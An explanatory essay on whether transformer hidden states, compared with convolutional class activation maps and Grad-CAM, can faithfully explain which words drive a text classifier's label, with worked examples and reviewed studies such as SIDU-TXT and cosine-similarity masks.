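# Hidden-layer outputs as explanations of transformer text classifiers

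## What a transformer layer outputs and what an explanation has to show

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "sport" or "business" for a news article. Many current classifiers are transformers, neural networks that turn each word into a list of numbers and then revise those lists in a series of steps called layers. The list that a layer outputs for one word is a hidden state. Since each word has its own hidden state, and anyone who runs the model can extract it, hidden states might be displayed over the text as a heatmap to show which words led to the label. Researchers do something similar with image classifiers, using class activation maps (sums of a network's internal responses, weighted by their importance for one class) to show which parts of a picture support the label "dog". Whether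 this works for text depends on what a transformer layer outputs and how much an explanation has to show.

### From a review to a table of numbers

Much of the research on this question uses BERT, a model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it in two stages. In pre-training, the model learned to fill in masked words in text from English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, and to predict whether one sentence followed another. In fine-tuning, they added a small output layer for a particular task and adjusted all the weights on labelled examples. The numbers below are for BERT-base, the smaller of their two models, which has 12 layers and 110 million parameters.

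A tokenizer first cuts the review "Not a dull minute." into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000. If each word and the full stop become one token, the review has five tokens. The tokenizer then adds a [CLS] token at the start and a separator token at the end, which makes seven positions.

For each position, the model looks up three learned vectors of 768 numbers and adds them together. One vector is for the token, one for its place in the sequence, and one for the sentence it belongs to, which matters when the input is a pair of sentences. The sums form the embedding, a table with seven rows, one per position, and 768 columns, one per feature. *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (Hou and Castanon, 2023) uses n for the number of rows and K for the number of columns, whereas the BERT paper uses H for the number of features and K for the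 number of labels. At this point, the row for "dull" depends only on the word and its place in the sequence.

The first layer changes that. Its design comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Each layer has two sub-layers, and the first of them is self-attention. From each row the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the row for "dull", it takes the dot product of that row's query with the key of every position, divides by the square root of the key's length, and passes the results through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights adding up to one. The new content for "dull" is the sum of all the value vectors under those weights. For all positions at once:

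Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values (this K is a matrix of keys, not the number of features) and d is the length of a key. If the weight on "not" is large, much of the value vector of "not" goes into the row for "dull". BERT-base does this twelve times in parallel in each layer, in twelve "heads" with separate weights, then joins the results and maps them back to 768 numbers per position.

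The other sub-layer is a feed-forward step. It expands each row to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the row back to 768. It processes each row separately with the same weights, so no information moves between positions.

After each sub-layer the model adds the sub-layer's input back to its output and normalises the sum:

output = LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

This addition is the residual connection. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, points out that the addition only works if each sub-layer returns vectors of the same length as those it received. So every layer of BERT-base takes in a table of seven rows by 768 columns and outputs one of the same shape, and the fourth row is the row for "dull" in every layer. This constant shape makes the heatmap idea tempting. Attention repeatedly blends information from other tokens into each row (context mixing), so only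 measurement can show how far the fourth row of a deep layer still represents "dull".

These outputs are easy to obtain. Hugging Face's *BERT*, the model's documentation page in a widely used software library, describes an option that returns the embedding table plus one table for each layer. For the short review, that makes 13 tables with 69,888 numbers in total.

### What reaches the classification head

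The output layer that turns hidden states into class scores is the classification head. In BERT it takes one vector, the last hidden state of the [CLS] token. Write h for that vector. The head holds a vector of 768 weights w for each class, and the score of class c is the dot product

y_c = w_c · h

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For two classes, the weights are 1,536 numbers, the only new parameters that Devlin and colleagues introduce in fine-tuning. Hugging Face's version of the model also passes the [CLS] state through a linear layer and a tanh function, which maps each value to between −1 and 1. Devlin and colleagues warn that the [CLS] state is not a meaningful representation of the sentence before fine-tuning, because pre-training trained it only to predict whether one sentence followed another.

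The other positions' last-layer states never reach the head, so six of the seven rows in the final table for "Not a dull minute." have no effect on the class scores. Replacing the last hidden state of "dull" with zeros would leave the scores exactly the same, and the gradient of the score with respect to that state (the rate at which the score changes as the state changes) is zero.

The same problem arises in image transformers with this kind of head. For this reason, MMPretrain's guide *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization* advises users of the image-classification toolkit not to use the last block's output as the target of a heatmap. Cheng et al. (2025), also writing about images, add that this design leaves the other tokens in the last layer untrained. All positions share the last layer's weights, so fine-tuning does change the last state of "dull", but the training objective never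 depends on what that state contains.

The word "dull" can still strongly affect the decision. Attention in layer 12 takes the word's state after layer 11 as one of its inputs and can carry information from it into the [CLS] row. The same holds for every layer below, so the state after layer 12 is the only hidden state of "dull" that cannot affect the decision. The information that [CLS] collects may also come from places a reader would not expect. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) traced the contributions to [CLS] in BERT on a set of sentence pairs and found that most of the context came from around the separator between the two sentences.

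Attention weights differ from hidden states, though writers on explanation often discuss them together. They measure how much each position draws on each other position, and each head has an n-by-n table of them. *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023) averages the last-layer attention of [CLS] over the heads to score each word. *Learning to Explain* (2026) keeps the twelve heads separate, adds the weights in the opposite direction, from each word to [CLS], and trains another network to turn them all into token scores. Using the opposite direction is a little odd in the last layer, because the weight with which "dull" draws on [CLS] there affects only the last state of "dull", which the classification head ignores. Such a weight may still correlate with importance, but it cannot have contributed to the model's decision.

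Not every classifier uses [CLS]. One common alternative averages the last hidden states of all positions and gives the average to the head. Every row of the final table then counts, and if the head is linear the score splits exactly into one share per position:

y_c = (1/n) Σ w_c · h_i

where h_i is the last hidden state at position i. Classifiers that people build from generative models, such as GPT or Llama, usually take the last token instead. In those models each position can attend only to itself and to what stands before it, so only the last position has access to the whole text. Picking it correctly takes some care. Sun, in *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`*, repaired a classifier that chose too early a token whenever filler tokens stood in front of the text, and that returned wrong scores without any error message. A heatmap method that suits one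 of these heads may fail on another, which is easy to forget when a paper just says "transformer".

### Feature maps and hidden states compared

A convolutional network applies filters to small windows of its input. A filter is a set of weights that covers, say, three pixels by three in an image, or three neighbouring words in a text. The network slides the filter over the input and computes one number at each position, which is high where the window matches the filter's pattern. It then usually sets negative numbers to zero, and the resulting grid is the filter's feature map. A cell in the first layer depends only on its own window, while a cell in the second layer depends on several neighbouring windows, which together span five words if each filter spans three. Vaswani and colleagues note that a single convolutional layer whose window is narrower than the text cannot connect every pair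 of positions, and that doing so takes a stack of layers.

| | Feature map (convolutional layer) | Hidden-state table (transformer layer) |
|---|---|---|
| What a row or cell stands for | A cell is the response of one filter at one place | A row is one token position with all its features; a cell is one feature at that position |
| Sign of the values | Zero or positive, after the usual cut-off | Positive or negative |
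| What can influence it | A window around that place, wider in deeper layers | The whole text, from the first layer on |

A column in a hidden-state table is the closest equivalent to a feature map, because it gives the value of one feature at every position. A large value in a feature map means that the filter found its pattern there, but in a column a large negative value may matter as much as a large positive one, and the table doesn't show which values matter.

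The difference in reach is more serious. Vaswani and colleagues note that the feed-forward step is equivalent to two convolutions with a window of one position, so this half of a transformer layer processes each position separately. The attention half combines information from different positions. Hou and Castanon conclude that scores line up with the input tokens at the embedding, where each row comes from one token, but not after the text has passed through a layer. That may be too strong, since the residual connection carries each row's old content forward. Still, unlike a convolutional network, a transformer has no built-in guarantee that a cell corresponds to a particular place in the input.

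### What counts as an explanation

An explanation, as heatmaps use the term, shows why a model gave a particular label to a particular text. It usually takes the form of token attribution. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) defines an attribution method as one that gives each token a relevance score for a class, and allows for a separate score for each number in the token's vector. Those separate scores then have to be combined into one per token because, as *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) observes, a single number in a word's vector need not carry any specific information. Images differ in this respect, since a viewer can interpret the brightness of a single pixel.

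A set of scores can look convincing but be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that forecast. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of how the model reached its forecast, which may be the worst case.

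Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would quickly learn when to trust the model, even though every highlight misrepresents how the model reached its decision.

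To measure plausibility, researchers compare an explanation with human rationales, the words or passages that annotators mark as the reason for a label. *ERASER* (2019) collects datasets with such markings and scores agreement with the annotators separately from faithfulness. To measure faithfulness, researchers commonly test whether the highlighted words alone lead the model to the same prediction (sufficiency) and whether the highlights include all the relevant words, so that removing them weakens the prediction (comprehensiveness). *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) applied these two measures to human rationales with several types of model and found that an explanation similar to a human rationale may not score high on either.

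We should not expect a faithful explanation to match a human annotator's reasons. Suppose a classifier labels "Not a dull minute." as negative because it responds to "dull" and misses the negation. An annotator would mark the whole phrase as a reason for "positive". A faithful explanation of the mistake would highlight only "dull", and it would be valuable because it disagrees with the annotator.

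The same review illustrates a limit of token attribution. Heatmaps rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, which Jacovi and Goldberg point out but do not endorse. In a classifier that handles the negation properly, "not" and "dull" affect the output jointly, so any division of the credit between them is partly a convention. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness, which may differ between tasks and inputs, rather than a binary judgment of faithful or unfaithful.

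### Four views

Some people already overlay layer outputs on a text. FAU's *Sentiment Analysis with Transformers*, a browser-based university demonstration, plots a positive and a negative score for each token and shows how they change through BERT's twelve layers. The plots are easy to follow, but fine-tuning trains the head to score only the last [CLS] state. Getting a class score for a token such as "dull" after layer 5 therefore means applying the head, or a substitute for it, to a vector the head was not trained on.

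Researchers disagree about whether the hidden states of a transformer classifier can show a reader, faithfully enough to be useful, which words led to a prediction. Some read the hidden states directly. In *Explaining Transformers Through Similarity Difference and Uniqueness Masks*, Parola, Jahromi and colleagues treat a word's similarity to [CLS] in the last layer as a sign of how much the word counted. Others hold that a hidden state explains a prediction only after its values are weighted by their effect on the class score, much as in class activation maps for images. Hou and Castanon accept the weighting but argue that the hidden states must also be translated back into words, because a position in a deep layer no longer corresponds to the word that started there. Sceptics reply that hidden states show what information a model holds, which can include a great deal that it never uses to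 make a prediction.

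## Convolutional feature maps as explanations, in images and in text

In one kind of image classifier, the heatmap over the picture is an exact breakdown of the class score. It is natural to compare a heatmap made from a transformer's hidden states with this one, so it matters what makes the breakdown exact and how much that exactness guarantees.

### From class score to heatmap

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the class activation map for networks that end in global average pooling and a linear head. Global average pooling averages each feature map from the last convolutional layer over all its cells, which leaves one number per filter. The linear head then computes the class score as a weighted sum of these numbers.

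Write f_k(x, y) for the value of feature map k at cell (x, y), and w_k for the weight of that map for the class in question. Zhou and colleagues set the head's constant term to zero and write the average as a plain sum, which changes only the scale. The class score is then

S = Σ_k w_k Σ_{x,y} f_k(x, y)

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the same score is also a sum over places:

S = Σ_{x,y} M(x, y), where M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y)

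M is the class activation map. Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps of four cells each. The first responds to fur and has the values 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the second responds to wheels and has the values 0, 0, 0 and 2. If the weights for "dog" are 2 and −1, M is 6, 2, 0 and −2, which add up to the "dog" score of 6. The fur in the first cell counts for "dog" and the wheel in the last cell counts against it.

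The next step, laying the map over the picture, is less exact. Zhou and colleagues stretch a grid of, say, 14 by 14 cells to the size of the image, but each cell responds to a window much larger than the patch it covers. The map also breaks down the score of only one class, whereas the label depends on how the scores of all the classes compare. Adding the same set of numbers to the weights of every class would change all the maps without changing any of the probabilities.

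Zhou and colleagues tested the maps by drawing a box around the largest region above 20% of the map's peak and comparing it with boxes people had drawn around the objects. For 37.1% of the test images, none of their best network's first five guesses had both the right label and a good enough box. AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes, had an error of 34.2%, so a network trained only on labels could locate objects almost as well. Average pooling did somewhat better than max pooling, which keeps only the highest cell of each map. Zhou and colleagues explain that every active cell raises an average, so training rewards a filter for responding to the whole object, while a maximum rewards it for finding one informative part.

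Many networks have further layers between the feature maps and the score, and Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided this by taking the weights from gradients. For each feature map A_k, they compute how fast the class score y changes with the value in each cell, and average over the Z cells:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_{i,j} ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

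The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative cells set to zero so that only evidence for the class remains:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

In a network with average pooling and a linear head, α_k equals w_k up to a constant factor, and Grad-CAM gives the class activation map without its negative cells. In other networks Grad-CAM is an approximation, and the cells no longer have to add up to the score. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weights as a partial linearisation of the layers above, which means treating the score as if it changed linearly with each value. The loss of localisation accuracy seems small in practice. On VGG-16, a standard image network, Grad-CAM had a localisation error of 46.4% over five guesses, against 45.1% for class activation maps. The unmodified network used with Grad-CAM also classified better than the version retrained for class activation maps, with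 a first-guess error of 30.4% against 33.4%.

### How far to trust the maps

A weighted sum of feature maps is more informative if the individual maps respond to things people can name. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how often they do. They combined several image collections in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each filter, they marked the places with the highest 0.5% of its activations and compared the marked area with the labelled area for each of 1,197 concepts. A filter counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the combined area. This threshold is low, since most of the marked area can lie outside the concept, but Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds did not change the ranking of networks.

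They also had human raters check the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In the last convolutional layer, the raters agreed with earlier hand-written descriptions for 194 of the 256 filters. They found the automatic label fitting for 71% of those, or a little over half the layer. In the first layer, the raters agreed with the descriptions for 57 of 96 filters and accepted only 37% of the automatic labels for those.

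Bau and colleagues then replaced the 256 values at each place with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixing was a rotation, so it lost no information, and a network that undid it would classify as before. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Concepts in this network therefore line up with single filters much more than chance would produce, but good classification doesn't require them to. So anyone who wants to read single features of a transformer's hidden state can't take the model's accuracy as evidence that each of its 768 features corresponds to a concept.

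Even a map with a recognisable shape may reveal little about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared several heatmap methods with an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and involves no classifier at all. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to its output. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests to catch such methods:

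- Replace the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and see whether the heatmap changes.
- Shuffle the labels of the training images, train a network until it has memorised the wrong labels, and compare its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network.

A method cannot be explaining what a network has learned if its heatmaps stay the same when the network's weights change. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues made by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by Guided Backprop. The fine detail that made Guided Grad-CAM more attractive than the blurry Grad-CAM map therefore did not depend on the network's weights.

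Some results were less clear-cut. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the input, viewers could still make out a bird after several blocks of the network had random weights, because the input image was still visible in the map. The signs of the values no longer bore any relation to those in the original map. Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how change is measured. On one measure of visual similarity, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

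Later work has questioned how much the tests can show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the images. On pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted the right object and passed. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that image methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. Researchers still use the test on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation for an image transformer and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Passing the test doesn't establish this, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

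### A filter on seven words

A text filter slides along one dimension instead of two. A filter of width l gives n − l + 1 values on a text of n words (*Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, 2020), so a three-word filter gives five values on the seven-word review "Honestly there was not a dull minute". The filter has separate weights for each of its three positions, so each word in a window contributes its own amount. The amounts below are invented, for a filter that responds to a negation followed by a negative word.

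| Output | Words in the window | Contributions of the three words | Sum | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honestly there was | 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | there was not | 0.0, 0.1, −0.9 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | was not a | 0.1, −0.5, 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | not a dull | 2.4, 0.3, 1.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 | a dull minute | 0.2, −0.6, 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |

The last column is the feature map. The value 4.6 depends only on "not a dull", because no other words in the review entered the calculation. If the network averages its feature maps and has a linear head, the class activation map is derived exactly as it is for images, with positions in the text replacing cells in the picture.

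The narrow window also limits what the filter can detect. If the reviewer had written "not a single dull minute", no three-word window would contain both "not" and "dull", so none of this filter's outputs could reflect that "not" negates "dull".

In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) studied what such filters detect after training. Their networks classified reviews of films, electronic products and businesses as positive or negative, using one convolutional layer with filters two, three and four words wide, followed by max pooling and a linear head. Max pooling keeps only each filter's highest value, so only the phrase that produced that value can affect the decision through that filter. Earlier explanations had highlighted all the phrases selected this way.

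Jacovi and colleagues found that many phrases win only because every filter has to pass on its highest value, even when nothing in the text resembles what the filter usually detects. They estimated a threshold for each filter, above which its value tends to agree with the predicted label. Setting everything below the thresholds to zero removed about 44% of the winning values in the film-review model, and accuracy rose slightly. A heatmap of all the winners would have highlighted the phrases behind those removed values too.

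A single filter can also detect unrelated kinds of phrases. One filter in the model for business reviews responded to "was super intriguing" and "also well worth", but also to "go wrong when". The last phrase fits with the others because reviewers in this collection mostly write "can't go wrong" and "won't go wrong". A heatmap that marked "go wrong" as evidence for a positive label would be faithful, but many readers would think it was broken.

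A filter's score can also depend on the absence of a word. In the electronics model, one filter gave "is extremely useful" a score of 9.5 and "is not useful" a score of 2.86, because "not" in the middle slot contributed −3.4. The heatmap for a text containing "is not useful" would probably show nothing at that phrase, even though the filter's response to "not" helped determine the label.

Finding the input that activates a filter most is a common way to learn what an image filter detects, but it works poorly for text. Jacovi and colleagues combined the highest-scoring word for each slot and got sequences such as "poorly displaying landfill". The highest-scoring phrase for the same filter in real reviews was "poorly designed junk". On average, the best real phrases scored 30% below the best artificial ones. The artificial maximum is partly noise, because words that rarely occur in high-scoring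 phrases can contribute a lot to the score without harming training.

Filters may also depend little on phrases. In *Interpreting Convolutional Networks Trained on Textual Data*, Marzban and Crick trained a network with two convolutional layers on IMDB film reviews, then shuffled the order of the five slots within each first-layer filter, froze that layer and retrained the rest. Test accuracy fell from 83.2% to 81.4%, compared with 67.9% when the first-layer weights were random. The retrained layers may have compensated for some of the shuffling, but the result suggests that many filters mainly detect single words. That would make heatmaps that mark single words less misleading.

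### Heatmaps from text filters

Jacovi and colleagues' thresholds require a linear head. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) uses a network with an extra layer before the output, so it adapts Grad-CAM. The adapted method, Grad-CAM-Text, multiplies each filter's highest value by the gradient of the class score with respect to that value, drops negative gradients, and credits the result to every word in the phrase that produced the value. The paper compares Grad-CAM-Text with eight other methods, including LIME, which repeatedly removes random words from a text and fits a linear model to the changes in the prediction.

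In one test, people saw only the three most important pieces of a text and guessed which class the classifier had chosen. Scores ran from −1 for confident wrong answers to 1 for confident right ones. On Amazon product reviews, LIME scored 0.69 and Grad-CAM-Text 0.65, against 0.06 for random words and 0.12 for random phrases. In another test, people saw highlights from two classifiers and tried to pick the better one. On the same reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlighting. The highlights therefore justified a label well but were of little use for noticing a bad model, where faithfulness matters most.

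One of their examples shows how a highlighted phrase can mislead. A reviewer of kitchen tongs complained that the handles "didn't fit comfortably in my hand", but the classifier narrowly classified the review as positive. Grad-CAM-Text identified "comfortably in my hand" as the leading evidence. The classifier may have missed the negation, or another filter may have detected it but been outweighed, and the highlighted phrase is consistent with both explanations.

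SIDU-TXT uses the feature maps differently. It grew out of SIDU, an image method that Muddamsetty, Jahromi and Moeslund (2020) designed to highlight whole objects without using gradients. Two eye specialists compared its heatmaps for 100 retinal images with those of RISE, a method based on random masks. One preferred SIDU's heatmaps for 84% of the images and the other for 93%. Jahromi, Muddamsetty and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to convolutional text classifiers in *SIDU-TXT*, and Parola, Jahromi and colleagues have applied it to transformers.

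1. The classifier has one convolutional layer with 128 filters, each five words wide, and so produces 128 feature maps. SIDU-TXT turns each map into a mask by setting values above 0.5 to one and the rest to zero, then stretches the mask to the length of the review.
2. It applies each mask to the review, blanking out every word where the mask is zero, and runs the classifier on the result. This gives 128 predictions P_i alongside the prediction P for the full review.
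3. It computes the similarity difference of each mask, SID_i = exp(−‖P − P_i‖ / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly the value falls. Despite its name, this number is high, close to one, when the words left by the mask lead to nearly the same prediction as the whole review.
4. It computes the uniqueness of each mask, U_i = Σ_j ‖P_i − P_j‖, which is high when the mask's prediction differs from those of the other masks.
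5. It multiplies the two to get a weight, W_i = SID_i · U_i, keeps the ten masks with the highest weights, and averages them with those weights. The result is one score per word.

The similarity difference is clearly connected to faithfulness, because it measures whether some words are enough to reproduce the prediction. Uniqueness is harder to justify. Muddamsetty and colleagues introduced it on the assumption that regions which stand out from others catch our attention, which concerns viewers rather than the classifier. It can also rank a mask above one that preserves the prediction better. Suppose the full review gets a probability of 0.95, three masks get 0.93, 0.60 and 0.50, and 2σ² is 1. The masks' weights are then about 0.75, 0.30 and 0.34, so the mask that gets 0.50 ranks above the one that gets 0.60.

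The masks are less precise for text than the heatmap suggests. A filter five words wide responds to five words together, while a stretched mask may mark only one or two of them. Muddamsetty, Jahromi and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation of Black-Box Model*, found that the cut-off made almost no difference for images, but Jahromi and colleagues report that for text it has a marked effect on which words the heatmap highlights. They chose its value by experiment.

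Jahromi and colleagues measured faithfulness on 100 IMDB reviews with deletion and insertion tests. These tests remove or add words in order of their score and measure the area under the curve of the model's output. The area should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SIDU-TXT | 0.551 | 0.154 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.431 | 0.207 |
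| LIME | 0.423 | 0.243 |

SIDU-TXT scores clearly higher on both. Some of its lead may come from the similarity between the test and the method, because both blank out words and measure how the prediction changes, often on texts unlike any in the training data. The comparison also covers only one classifier, and Jahromi and colleagues report averages without their spread.

To measure plausibility, Jahromi and colleagues asked four people to mark up to ten words and five sentences in each of 50 short reviews, and pooled the answers. SIDU-TXT agreed best with the marked words when the threshold for counting a word as highlighted was low. As the paper describes the calculation, however, it considers only highlighted words that people had also marked, so it does not penalise a method for highlighting irrelevant words as well. The sentence comparison does penalise this, and in it SIDU-TXT reached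 an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.50, against 0.38 for Grad-CAM and 0.29 for LIME.

In a harder trial, Jahromi and colleagues trained a second classifier on files from Denmark's Refugee Appeals Board to predict whether the board would grant or reject an asylum claim. Three experts in asylum law then judged heatmaps for three files of about 5,000 words each, without knowing which method had produced each heatmap. SIDU-TXT highlighted the grounds of the claim, travel routes, and the applicant's citizenship, religion and ethnicity, but sometimes missed documentation of what the applicant had been through. Grad-CAM covered medical assessments and the order of events better, but also highlighted many stop words (words such as "the" and "of"). LIME highlighted mostly stop words. The experts found neither SIDU-TXT nor Grad-CAM sufficient.

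Three experts and three files are too few to rank the methods, and the experts' verdict doesn't show whether the heatmaps or the classifier were at fault. The experts were looking for what matters in law, while the classifier had learned which words were associated with rejection in past files. If those words include the applicant's ethnicity, a faithful heatmap should highlight it, and a lawyer should object to the classifier rather than the heatmap.

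### What ties an activation to a place

This applies to text as well as images. In the seven-word example, the value 4.6 corresponds to "not a dull" just as a cell in an image network's feature map corresponds to a patch of the image. In both cases, convolution links each activation to a place in the input because its filters have a window of fixed size.

The exact division of the score comes instead from average pooling and a linear head. A transformer can also average its last hidden states and apply a linear head, but every word in the review can influence the share at "dull", whereas in the convolutional classifier only the words in the window can. Image transformers have the same problem.

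In a convolutional network, the link between an activation's position and particular parts of the input weakens with depth, because each layer widens the window an activation depends on. After three layers of filters three words wide, the middle activation for the seven-word review depends on the whole text, so its position no longer rules out any word as its source. The convincing results on text, by Jacovi and colleagues and by Jahromi and colleagues, come from networks with a single convolutional layer.

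## The view that hidden states can be read directly

BERT's last six layers work from the table of hidden states after layer 6 and don't use the words again, so that table contains everything in the review that can still affect the label. This is the best argument for reading hidden states directly, without gradients or another network trained to translate them. Hidden states are part of the classifier's own calculation, whereas LIME fits a simpler model that may be wrong about the classifier.

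Reading hidden states also takes little computation, since a single run of the classifier produces the label and every layer's table. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) points out that Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, needs repeated forward and backward passes through the network. The paper adds that methods that alter the text can produce inputs unlike the ones the model was trained for. The tables also show how a word's representation changes from layer to layer, which a single heatmap over the input cannot show.

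Each layer represents a word with 768 numbers, which must be reduced to one for a heatmap. Researchers have tried distances between hidden states, similarity to the [CLS] state and the length of the vector. None of these scores is calculated from the label, so each needs a separate argument that it is related to the prediction.

### Plots of every layer

van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *VisBERT*, built a web tool that draws each token as a dot and lets the user step through BERT's layers. They preferred hidden states to attention weights because a hidden state shows the outcome of a whole layer. They did not claim that the numbers mean anything on their own, and call the raw vectors "not directly interpretable". Instead they treat the distance between two tokens' vectors as a sign of how closely the model relates them. To get from 768 dimensions to a flat picture, the tool uses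 principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the dots differ most.

Their models answer questions about a passage by marking where the answer starts and ends. Across three collections of questions, van Aken and colleagues describe four phases:

1. In the first layers, tokens cluster by topic, much as they would in a fixed dictionary of word vectors.
2. In the middle layers, names cluster with their attributes in this particular passage.
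3. In the third quarter, the tokens of the question move close to those of the facts needed to answer it.
4. In the last layers, the answer moves away from everything else.

The plots can also help explain errors. When a model gave a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong person's name, the third phase often showed the question next to the wrong fact. When the answer was completely wrong, the phases often failed to appear, and the dots stayed in one cloud or kept their early clusters by topic.

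This is useful for debugging a model, but it applies only partly to text classification. A question-answering head scores every token as a possible start or end of the answer, so it uses every token's final hidden state, and training directly rewards the model for separating the answer from the rest of the text. Training a classifier that uses [CLS] does not directly reward separating the words behind a label. The earlier phases might still appear in such a classifier, but they would show how the model groups words, not which group led to the label "positive".

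The two-dimensional plots also have limits. The tool fits the two directions separately for every text and every layer, so a dot's move from left to right between layers may not reflect a meaningful change. The directions along which tokens differ most may also have little effect on the output. Van Aken and colleagues described the phases from what they saw in the plots and did not count how often they occur.

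### Similarity to [CLS]

Abbasi and colleagues argue that in a [CLS] classifier, the [CLS] position starts with the same vector for every text, and attention then builds its final state from the other tokens. The tokens that mattered most should therefore resemble that final state most.

Parola and colleagues used this idea to bring SIDU, the mask-based method from image classification, to transformers. The publication list of a University of Pisa co-author places their pilot study in the proceedings of ICAI-TEMS 2025, a new conference that IEEE, the engineering association, scheduled for 11–14 November 2025 in Rende, Italy. A transformer has no feature maps from which to cut masks, so they cut them from the cosine similarity between each token's last hidden state h_i and that of [CLS]:

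sim(i) = h_i · h_CLS / (‖h_i‖ ‖h_CLS‖)

The simpler masks, which they call cosine similarity masks, keep every token whose similarity reaches a threshold τ:

M_τ(i) = 1 if sim(i) ≥ τ, otherwise 0

The threshold starts high enough to keep only the most similar token and falls until the mask keeps the whole text. The second kind comes from persistent homology, a branch of mathematics that studies which groups of points stay connected as a threshold changes. Parola and colleagues turn each similarity into an angle and compare the angles of every pair of tokens:

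θ_i = arccos(sim(i)), D(i, j) = exp(−|θ_i − θ_j|)

The method links two tokens when D(i, j) reaches a threshold ε, and repeats this for a series of thresholds. The mask includes tokens that repeatedly appear in groups and excludes those that remain alone. With either kind of mask, the method runs the classifier on each masked text, then weights and averages the masks as SIDU-TXT does.

A homology mask can drop the word most similar to [CLS] and keep words that are far from it. Suppose one word is at an angle of 0.3 from [CLS] and three others are at 1.20, 1.22 and 1.25. The last three are linked at any threshold up to about 0.97, while the first word's closest link has a value of only 0.41. At a threshold of 0.9, the mask therefore drops the first word and keeps the other three. Two words can also count as close when they differ from [CLS] in unrelated ways, because D compares only the sizes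 of their angles.

The cosine masks avoid this, and they depend more on the hidden states than one might expect from a method that runs the classifier repeatedly. Each mask contains all the tokens of the stricter masks before it, so any mask that contains a word also contains every word more similar to [CLS]. Since the weights are never negative, the final heatmap ranks the words by their similarity to [CLS], apart from ties. The runs on masked texts determine only how steeply the scores fall.

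Parola and colleagues compared the heatmaps with human rationales for film reviews. They averaged the scores over the words that annotators had marked as relevant and over the remaining words, where an ideal method would get 1 and 0. These are the results for BERT, with the difference added:

| Method | Relevant words | Other words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homology masks | 0.821 | 0.814 | 0.007 |
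| Cosine masks | 0.735 | 0.341 | 0.394 |
| SHAP | 0.583 | 0.030 | 0.553 |
| LIME | 0.312 | 0.011 | 0.301 |

SHAP, like LIME, estimates how much each word contributes by running the classifier on altered texts. Parola and colleagues conclude that the homology masks don't work. They find the cosine masks closer to human reasoning than SHAP or LIME because the masks highlight connected phrases, as annotators do, instead of scattered words. They concede that the cosine masks also highlight words that no annotator marked.

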